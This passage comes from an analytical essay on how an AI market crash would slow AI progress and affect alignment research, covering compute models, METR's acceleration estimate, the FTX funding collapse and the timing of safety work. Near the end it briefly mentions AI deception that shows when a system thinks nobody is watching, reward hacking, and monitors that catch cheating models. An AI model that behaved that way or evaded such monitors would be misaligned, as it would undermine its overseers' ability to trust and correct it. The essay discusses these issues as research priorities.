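If experiments stop growing, the proportional rule, applied literally, gives no further growth. But the rule describes the pace after methods have finished adjusting, which takes many years in this case. Until then, the same amount of experimenting still improves methods, but by a smaller percentage each year. How fast the gains shrink depends on β, a value Whitfill and colleagues did not need to choose. If β is 1, a fixed amount of experimenting adds the same absolute amount to A every year.

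In the first year that amount is 1.265 times the starting level, so A rises from 1 to 2.27. The horizon grows by a factor of 2.27^0.454, or about 1.45, compared with 3.3 on the old trend.

| Years after the freeze | Quality of methods | Horizon, compute frozen | Horizon, old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3× | 1.45× | 3.3× |
| 2 | 3.5× | 1.8× | 11× |
| 3 | 4.8× | 2.0× | 35× |

Progress slows sharply but doesn't stop. The horizon takes three years to double, where it used to take seven months.

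The choice of β has a fairly small effect in the first year. The horizon grows 1.56-fold with β at 0.5 and 1.33-fold with β at 2. The growth rate of methods is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* cites a newer estimate of about 6-fold, which raises the horizon growth to 1.6-fold in the same calculation. If ε is then lowered so that the model still reproduces the old trend, the horizon growth falls back to 1.47-fold.

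The recent pace is harder to fit, because a horizon that grows tenfold a year requires either methods that improve about 40-fold a year, far above the usual estimates, or an elasticity of about 0.87. Perhaps companies have found training methods that lengthen the horizon more for a given increase in compute. Either way, freezing compute would cut the first year's gain from tenfold to about twofold.

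### Diminishing returns and spare chips

Whitfill and colleagues saw a bend in their Llama and Qwen data, so they ran the forecast again with an elasticity that falls as compute grows. Under OpenAI's plan, this lengthened the delay in reaching week-long tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven, because each further step needed more compute than the one before. They write that their main forecast understates the delay if returns do diminish.

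Models reached week-long tasks in 2026, which is evidence against a strong version of this claim. A mild version could still be true, because compute was growing quickly throughout and may have hidden the effect.

The paper also assumes that training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, but a laboratory could change those shares in a crash. Whitfill and colleagues assume in an appendix that training takes a tenth of research compute. A laboratory whose research compute was frozen at 100 units could then move from 10 units for training and 90 for experiments to 40 and 60. By the model's arithmetic, with λ at 0.95, the fourfold jump in training compute would outweigh the lost experiments, and the horizon would grow about 2.5-fold in the first year instead of 1.45-fold. A second fourfold jump would be impossible because it would need 160 units.

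Laboratories could also move chips from serving users to research. If customers left and a laboratory could double its research compute once, then hold it there, the horizon would grow about 2.4-fold in the first year and 1.3-fold in the second. The laboratory would have to own the chips or be unable to cancel its lease, and it would need money to run them. Chips already on order would have the same effect, and hyperscalers have ordered many for 2027.

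### AI that does the research

The model explicitly rules out the possibility that extra labour, whether from people or AI systems, could speed up research, because it treats compute as the only constraint on better methods. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, is the best evidence that extra labour can speed up research.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks estimating how fast Anthropic is improving its models, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, staffing and training compute, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The measure they could publish was Anthropic's in-house version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates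 Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Other reasonable choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that this drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that capabilities jumped once in the spring and the pace didn't change. The faster trend appears when unreleased models are included. Using public data, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three of its four measures of capability.

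METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Anthropic redacted much of the reasoning behind these judgements, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's judgements have some credibility because its staff had not expected a large acceleration.

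*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but not on this assessment. She also treats progress as the product of methods and compute. If compute grows as before and total progress doubles, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better methods also takes experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the pace rises only with the square root of labour, so a threefold gain takes nine times the labour. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates that AI's help is about tenfold, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff report about twelvefold. The agreement is reassuring but not proof, because people may overrate how much a new tool helps them.

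If Cotra is roughly right, a shortage of labour was holding back research at the leading laboratories, and relieving it doubled the pace. The paper's central simplification would then no longer describe those laboratories.

### Do AI researchers need more chips?

It is unclear whether research would also keep its speed without more compute. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but it was studying a company with money to spend on compute, and a crash would take that money away.

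In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that research compute contributed more to Anthropic's acceleration than METR allows. A company whose researchers become much more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments, since untested ideas are worth little. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that is a separate budget. After counting the extra research compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

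He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By that formula, a laboratory that lost half its research compute but kept its labour would progress about 27% more slowly. With ten times the labour and the same compute, it would progress about 3.5 times as fast.

Formulas of this kind assume that enough extra labour can always make up for missing compute, which may be wrong. If each idea needs an experiment of a certain size, a laboratory that is already using all its chips gains nothing from more ideas, and losing half its compute would halve its progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this on data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Labour could replace compute in one version of their model, but not in a second version that allowed for experiments growing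 along with the largest models.

AI labour also competes with experiments for the same chips. But better methods let each chip do more AI work, which could keep research going even when the number of chips is fixed.

The frozen-compute illustration can include that effect. Suppose AI does the research, and the AI labour a laboratory gets from its frozen chips rises in step with the quality of its methods. In the estimates that Whitfill and colleagues use, labour has a weight of 0.67, experimental compute has a weight of 0.33, and λ/β is 0.95. Under these assumptions, the horizon grows 1.6-fold in the first year instead of 1.45-fold, and about 3-fold over three years instead of 2-fold.

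Progress still fades because 0.67 × 0.95 is about 0.64, which is below 1. Each doubling in the quality of methods speeds research up by less than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down. If the product were above 1, progress would accelerate even on a fixed stock of chips, and a funding crash would hardly matter to anyone who already had enough chips.

Parker Whitfill no longer seems sure whether an acceleration in AI progress would last. In July 2026, he and his fellow economist Tom Cunningham wrote a note for METR (2026), based on a paper they had written with seven others. They list things that could make an acceleration end early, including shortages of data, training compute, experiments and compute for running models. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also call their numerical estimates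 very loose.

The failures on METR's less checkable tasks are relevant because a choice between research directions is also hard to check, and may take months to prove right or wrong. Companies have improved their models at coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, which needs a quick way to tell success from failure. As long as people choose the research directions, AI labour speeds up testing ideas more than selecting them, and selecting well matters most to a laboratory with few chips.

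### Short delays and long ones

The delay depends considerably on the milestone. The table gives the time to get from week-long tasks, which models can do now, to month-long ones. The estimates use the recent pace and the same simple model, with β at 1, and leave out any help from AI in research. The ranges come from the two explanations of the recent pace, faster methods or a higher elasticity.

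| Research compute after the crash | Time to month-long tasks |
|---|---|
| Grows as fast as recently | 7 months |
| Grows half as fast | 15 months |
| Doubles once, then stops growing | 8 to 18 months |
| Stops growing at once | 3 to 6 years |

The last row is the least realistic, because companies would still be receiving chips they had ordered and could move other chips from serving customers to research. A crash would therefore probably delay the next milestone by months. Todd's guess that a 50% fall in AI shares would cause a delay of a couple of years looks a little long on these numbers, if we count only the delay in reaching month-long tasks.

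At the recent pace, AI would take 20 months to progress from week-long tasks to year-long ones, which are about fifty times as long. If compute doubled once and then stopped growing, the same model would put year-long tasks at least 18 years away. That figure is not a literal forecast, because AI systems that could do a month of research unaided would surely do some and speed up progress, but it suggests how much later milestones depend on compute growth resuming.

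Revenue could keep compute growing after investors leave. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Todd describes a cycle in which better models bring in revenue that buys more compute. OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn suggests that this cycle can slow for one company even while its models improve.

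People who expect AI to take over most AI research soon have another reason to think a crash would cause only a small delay. Cotra calculates that if the resulting acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. On that view, a crash would have to come very soon and take effect immediately to make much difference, which is unlikely because changes in spending take time to affect compute.

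The case for a long delay assumes that three problems occur together: returns diminish, laboratories lay off researchers as they cut compute, and AI labour turns out to need as many experiments as human researchers did. Each is plausible, and their effects would grow over time as the chips already on order arrived and laboratories placed no new orders. Laboratories would mostly avoid these effects in a crash of a year or two, but not in one that lasted five.

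Outsiders may get early evidence of which kind of delay is under way. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to report how it divides its compute. If money became scarce and the share going to research rose, the company would be doing what the third row of the table describes. If Anthropic instead moved chips from research to serving paying customers, progress could slow before any cut in total compute.

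## When alignment work would have the most effect

A crash that delayed advanced AI would give researchers more time for alignment work, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. But it could also take away their funding, colleagues and support from politicians. Alignment researchers suddenly lost a major funder in 2022.

### The collapse of FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, once worth $32 billion, went bankrupt in November 2022. Its founder Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud, had become a large funder of AI safety, which includes alignment work and policies to prevent harm from AI. He and his associates had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organisations, according to New York Times figures in *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* (2022). Anthropic received $500 million of this, so the others had a little over $400,000 each on average.

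The FTX Future Fund, which had earmarked $30 million for AI safety, was nine months old when its staff resigned together. They wrote that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). Some academics never received their money, and others tried to repay grants before a court could make them, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute. PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding* reports that one doctoral student at Cambridge had to drop out.

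The largest remaining funder was Open Philanthropy, which advises Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna on their giving. It had no money in FTX, but it later reported that in 2022, the year FTX collapsed, its own available assets fell by about half, largely because Meta's shares fell.

Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI safety and related areas, as Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, announced in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (2022). It kept paying existing grants and still considered urgent requests. The pause lasted less than two months, but the standard for new grants afterward was much stricter. Staff ranked nearly all the grants they had made in the previous 18 months, along with some of FTX's, and worked out how far down the list a sustainable budget would reach. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own spending would clearly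 have met the new standard, and another 30% might have, according to Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*.

Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* invited people who lost funding in FTX's collapse to request replacement funding. Besides its grants to organisations, Open Philanthropy spent $753,162 on helping individuals change careers. By early 2024 it planned to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, partly because FTX's collapse had left stronger projects without a funder. But its grants in that area had not grown much in 2023, so the funding gap lasted at least a year.

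A reader of Karnofsky's announcement argued that each remaining dollar should do an unusually large amount of good, since the researchers, the ideas and the people able to judge them were still there. Another replied that some of FTX's projects were not worth saving, and suggested three-month grants to help their staff find other work. Both could be right. After a crash, a donor with cash can choose from more good projects, but someone has to judge them before the teams disperse.

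FTX failed because of fraud at a cryptocurrency company, so its collapse is weak evidence of how AI companies would behave in a crash. It is better evidence of how fast a small field can lose people when it relies on a few donors. The lost funding also did not give alignment researchers more time, since OpenAI released ChatGPT the month FTX collapsed.

### Donors who own AI shares

Benjamin Todd warned in *AI stocks could crash* that many donors to AI safety hold wealth tied to AI shares. As far as he could tell in 2024, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation still held shares in Meta, though Moskovitz had been selling them gradually, and other donors owned stakes in Anthropic. Todd expected a crash to hit other shares and cryptocurrencies too, which might halve donors' capital. He thought the resulting funding squeeze would probably be milder than the one in 2023, and advised safety organisations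 to plan for it.

Some donors deliberately hold AI shares, a strategy called mission hedging. Suppose $100 million in AI shares would grow to $300 million if AI advanced quickly and shrink to $50 million if it disappointed. Bonds would stay at about $100 million either way. The shares would give the donor more money when AI is advancing fast and alignment work is urgent, and less when researchers have more time.

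The strategy works only if share prices follow AI's progress. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, a post on a forum for effective altruism, the movement many of these donors belong to, points out that AI shares would probably collapse if advanced AI went badly, which is when the field would need money most. In the sell-off of late 2026, Nvidia lost nearly half its value while models kept improving, so donors using this strategy had less money and no extra time for alignment work. This counts against the usual reply that falling shares mostly mean AI matters less than investors thought.

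Another reader of Todd's post proposed the opposite hedge. Someone who thinks alignment will probably fail without a long delay could hold assets that gain when AI shares fall. They would then have more money in the only scenario where it could make a difference. Todd objected that selling AI shares could be costly, because they might beat a broad index tenfold if AI transformed the economy. But he was also uneasy about holding them, since a donor whose fortune depends on AI companies has a reason to go easy on rules that would hurt them, and outsiders may trust the donor's grantees less.

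Whether either hedge works depends on what causes the crash. A fund that kept enough cash for two years of grants would give up some return, but it could keep paying researchers whatever the cause.

### Teams inside and outside the laboratories

Many alignment researchers work for the companies that build the leading models, because they need access to those models. Their teams share chips and a budget with the rest of the company. Companies in financial trouble have tended to cut research before development, as those that had to refinance in 2008 did, and alignment work includes both. A customer will not pay for an AI agent that ignores instructions or deletes the wrong files, so a laboratory has a commercial reason to keep fixing such faults. Research on dangers that would appear only in much more capable systems earns nothing yet, and nobody would notice its absence for years. A laboratory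 under cost pressure would probably keep fixing current faults and cut the research on future dangers.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects a crash to do fairly little damage to the largest developers. In *Bubble Politics*, written soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, he predicts lower valuations, somewhat less compute and slightly fewer recruits. He thinks many of their staff are there because they believe in the mission, and that companies have already committed most of the money for the next few years of building. Belief in the mission probably motivates alignment researchers more than most staff, but even if they want to stay, their managers might close the team.

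If a laboratory failed, another might hire its researchers. A reader of *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, a late-2025 post about large language models (LLMs), expects surviving companies such as Google to be able to hire whichever of the failed companies' researchers they want. The alignment researchers they hired would keep working, but at fewer companies, so a change of priorities at one company could end more of the work.

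Universities and non-profits would lose donations but gain cheaper chips and a larger pool of people to hire. A non-profit with $10 million a year might spend $6 million on 20 researchers and $4 million on computing. If a crash halved both its income and the rent for chips, and researchers accepted $250,000 instead of $300,000, it could afford as much computing as before but only 12 researchers, so it would lose eight people who knew its work. The remaining 12 could each run more experiments, which matters for people who study existing models, since studying a model takes far less computing than training one.

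Cheaper labour would help alignment groups most if they had money to hire early in a crash, because people who lose their jobs soon find new ones. A group that could hire in the first months would have a much better choice of candidates than one that had to wait two years for donors to recover.

### Credibility and political attention

People who warn about advanced AI have earned much of their credibility by predicting faster progress than politicians expected. Leicht thinks a crash would damage that credibility even if the technology kept advancing, because officials would take falling share prices as evidence that the predictions were wrong. Officials also keep notes of old meetings and would compare what advisers said before and after the crash.

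Governments would also find it harder to defend policies that favour AI companies, such as faster permits for data centres, and the opponents who lost those arguments would reopen them. Rules against catastrophic risks would suffer too. In Leicht's view, neither the American right nor the left reliably supports them, because the right dislikes regulation and the left doubts that AI will be as powerful as Silicon Valley expects. He fears that populist politicians would instead crack down on technology companies in ways that did little about the most serious risks.

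Todd worries about a spiral in which donors have less to give, projects close, and morale drops. Critics would call the field alarmist, which would lower morale further and make the next round of fundraising harder. He also thinks a crash would reduce the urgency of policy for several years. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* adds that talented young people might avoid the subject, which would do lasting harm to a field that is still small.

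Campaigners who want to stop AI development also see an opportunity in a crash. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* describes it as a chance to restrict a weakened industry. The post blames the AI safety field for being unready, partly because its researchers and funders have worked so closely with the laboratories, and proposes funding a separate movement outside the field.

Events in the autumn of 2026 gave some support to Leicht's fear of populism but little to the idea that politicians would lose interest in AI. Voters backed moratoriums on new data centres while AI shares were falling. This showed some continued attention to AI, though such moratoriums would not govern how laboratories test their models. The sell-off was only two months old by early December, and it came during a period of rapid, visible technical progress. A crash after a disappointing year for the models would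 be a harder test of whether political interest lasts.

Leicht advises staying quiet for a while after a crash. Someone who insists that they predicted only a technical trend, and never said the bubble would last, may be right and still fail to persuade people. Todd suggests that before a crash, people avoid exaggerating what AI will do in the near term, so that the case for safety does not seem to depend on it. Leicht already doubted in 2025 that such hedging would work, because sceptics would quote it as an admission.

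### Early work and late work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord discusses when to do different kinds of work on existential risk. He starts with a problem he calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the less anyone knows about what it will look like, so specific research done early may address the wrong problem or repeat what others would have done anyway with better tools. He guessed that such research could be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

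Other work is worth more when it comes early:

- Course setting means finding out which direction to take. A correction made early saves more wasted effort.
- Self-improvement means acquiring skills, such as a degree, that last for the rest of a career.
- Growth means recruiting people or raising money. Ord thinks an hour spent on building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later.
- Serial depth is the number of stages that have to follow one another, as the floors of a skyscraper do. Extra workers cannot replace a late start.

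Ord was least sure about serial depth, because examples from business suggested lead times of only a couple of years. He also allowed for some early technical research, which can show whether a risk is real and attract other researchers to it.

In 2014, surveys of experts suggested that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. The gap now looks much shorter, so the difficulty of foreseeing which work will help is a weaker reason to wait. Alignment researchers in 2026 can study systems that do a week's work unaided, which did not exist in 2014. By Ord's reasoning, more of today's effort should go into specific systems than he recommended then.

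If a crash delayed advanced AI, the extra time would favour training people, founding research groups and working out which approach to take. But alignment research would be unusually hard to expand after a crash, because it would have less money for salaries and a worse reputation with potential recruits. Choosing an approach would suffer less, because it needs few people and a crash would bring new evidence about which kinds of AI were succeeding.

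The value of extra time also depends on how many people remain to use it. Suppose 100 alignment researchers expect advanced AI in five years, which gives them 500 researcher-years. A crash that delays advanced AI by two years but leaves money for only 60 of them would reduce the total to 420. The field would have to keep about 71 researchers to match the original 500. But if the work had many stages that had to be done in order, 60 people with seven years might get further than 100 people with five.

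People who favour work aimed at early AI argue that if it arrives soon, there will be little time to prepare and only the people working now can deal with the danger, whereas many others will be able to work on dangers that come later. Ord accepts much of this in *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay also published by the research organisation Forethought. He says governments, universities and civil society should give early AI more weight than its probability alone would justify, because they would be least prepared for it. Direct work on safety is also worth more now because the field is more neglected than it is likely to be later.

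But Ord suspects that professionals in AI safety already lean heavily towards scenarios where AI arrives early, and may neglect projects that take five years or longer. His own forecast for transformative AI, roughly the point at which AI could take over the world if it were misaligned, has a median of 2038 and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* who is known for expecting AI soon, gives a range from 2027 to beyond 2050.

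Ord applies this to writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so a book keeps 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. For someone who puts the chance at 50%, it keeps only half. If a crash lowered that person's estimate from 50% to 35%, every project with a five-year wait would become 30% more valuable to them, while a project that takes effect next year would gain nothing.

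Ord gave these figures in March 2026, before the rapid progress that METR measured later that year, and some readers will now want to raise the chance of early AI. A crash would be a reason to lower it again. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July, he says it is a common mistake to assume that inputs to AI will keep growing at the same rate.

He also expects the world to be different if the arrival is late. Today's leading companies may have gone bankrupt when a bubble burst, and other people will be in government. Plans that rely on a particular company's policies, or on a good relationship with its managers, would then lose their value, while training, published methods and general knowledge would keep theirs.

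### What would carry over to a different kind of AI

A crash might also change which systems alignment researchers need to understand. Much current work concerns language models, many of which write out their reasoning before they answer. Some of that work relies on reading this reasoning for signs of cheating. A world model of the kind LeCun favours might leave no readable reasoning to check.

Interpretability research, which examines the numbers inside a neural network to find out what it has learned, would probably carry over in part. Some techniques could still apply because nearly all the new laboratories use neural networks, but findings about one language model's inner workings would not describe a system trained on video. The ideas behind deception tests would also carry over, because whether a system behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching matters for any capable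 AI. However, researchers would have to rewrite tests made of English prompts.

Some alignment work hardly depends on how an AI system is designed. Limiting what an AI agent can do without human approval, or logging its actions for a second system to check, would help with almost any system that acts on a computer. Research on reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend, might become more important if Silver's approach succeeded.

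Similarly, only some earlier work remained useful after the field moved away from expert systems. The hand-written rules were useless to people who trained neural networks, but the speech researchers' practice of agreeing on tests in advance lasted through several generations of methods.

*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* argues that if language models turn out not to lead to human-level AI, alignment researchers would have more time and could use the existing models as research tools. The post also recommends working out why the models fell short, to help people judge the next candidate, and cooperating more with researchers who study present harms such as manipulation. Its view that language models were improving only slowly outside coding is out of date after the progress of 2026. If money ran out now, language models would probably still be the leading approach afterwards,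 and most of the work on them would still be useful.

### Two projects and the chance of a crash

These invented numbers illustrate the choice between two projects. Project A builds a monitor that catches cheating by today's language models. It is worth 10 if the boom continues, because companies will use it at once on very capable models, and 4 after a crash, because some of it will be obsolete by the time advanced AI arrives. Project B trains new researchers. It is worth 3 if the boom continues, because AI will arrive before most of them are ready, and 9 after a crash.

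If p is the probability of a crash, A is worth 10 − 6p on average and B is worth 3 + 6p. The two are equal when 12p = 7, so B is better once a crash is more than 58% likely. At even odds, A is worth 7 and B is worth 6.

Someone who wanted to avoid regret would choose A however likely a crash was. A is 5 worse than the best choice if a crash comes, while B is 7 worse if the boom continues. Ord counts this way of choosing among the common mistakes, because it minimises regret when the aim should be to do the most good.

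That probability is hard to estimate. In 2024 Todd used the prices of options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares later, to calculate that Nvidia had about a 15% chance of losing more than half its value within a year. If that chance were the same and independent each year, the chance of at least one such fall in five years would be 56%. But a fall in one company's shares need not reduce spending on AI, so the chance of a crash that delays AI must be lower.

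The illustration also assumes that the same money and staff are available in both worlds. If a crash halved donors' wealth and what each project could achieve, A would be worth 2 and B 4.5 in that world, and B would be the better choice only if the chance of a crash were above 74%. But a surviving project might matter more if most other teams had closed and nobody else was doing the same work. The table shows how far such changes move the threshold.

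| Assumption about the world after a crash | B is better if a crash is more likely than |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 58% |
| Each project achieves half as much, for lack of money | 74% |
| Each project is worth 1.5 times as much, because others have closed | 48% |
| Language models still lead, so A is worth 6 | 70% |
| A's team can switch to B after the crash, for a value of 7 | 78% |

The threshold is above 50% in most rows because A's advantage in a boom is larger than B's advantage in a crash. Different figures would change that. The field as a whole can fund both projects, and probably should, since the tenth team building monitors will add less than the first.

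The last row depends on the team having money when the crash comes, which the grantees of the FTX Future Fund did not have. Suppose the team keeps a tenth of its budget in reserve. A is then worth 9 instead of 10 if the boom continues, and if there is a crash, the reserve lets the team switch to B for a value of 7. If the probability of a crash is p, this plan has an expected value of 9 − 2p. That is better than spending everything on A if p is above 25%, and better than starting with B if p is below 75%.
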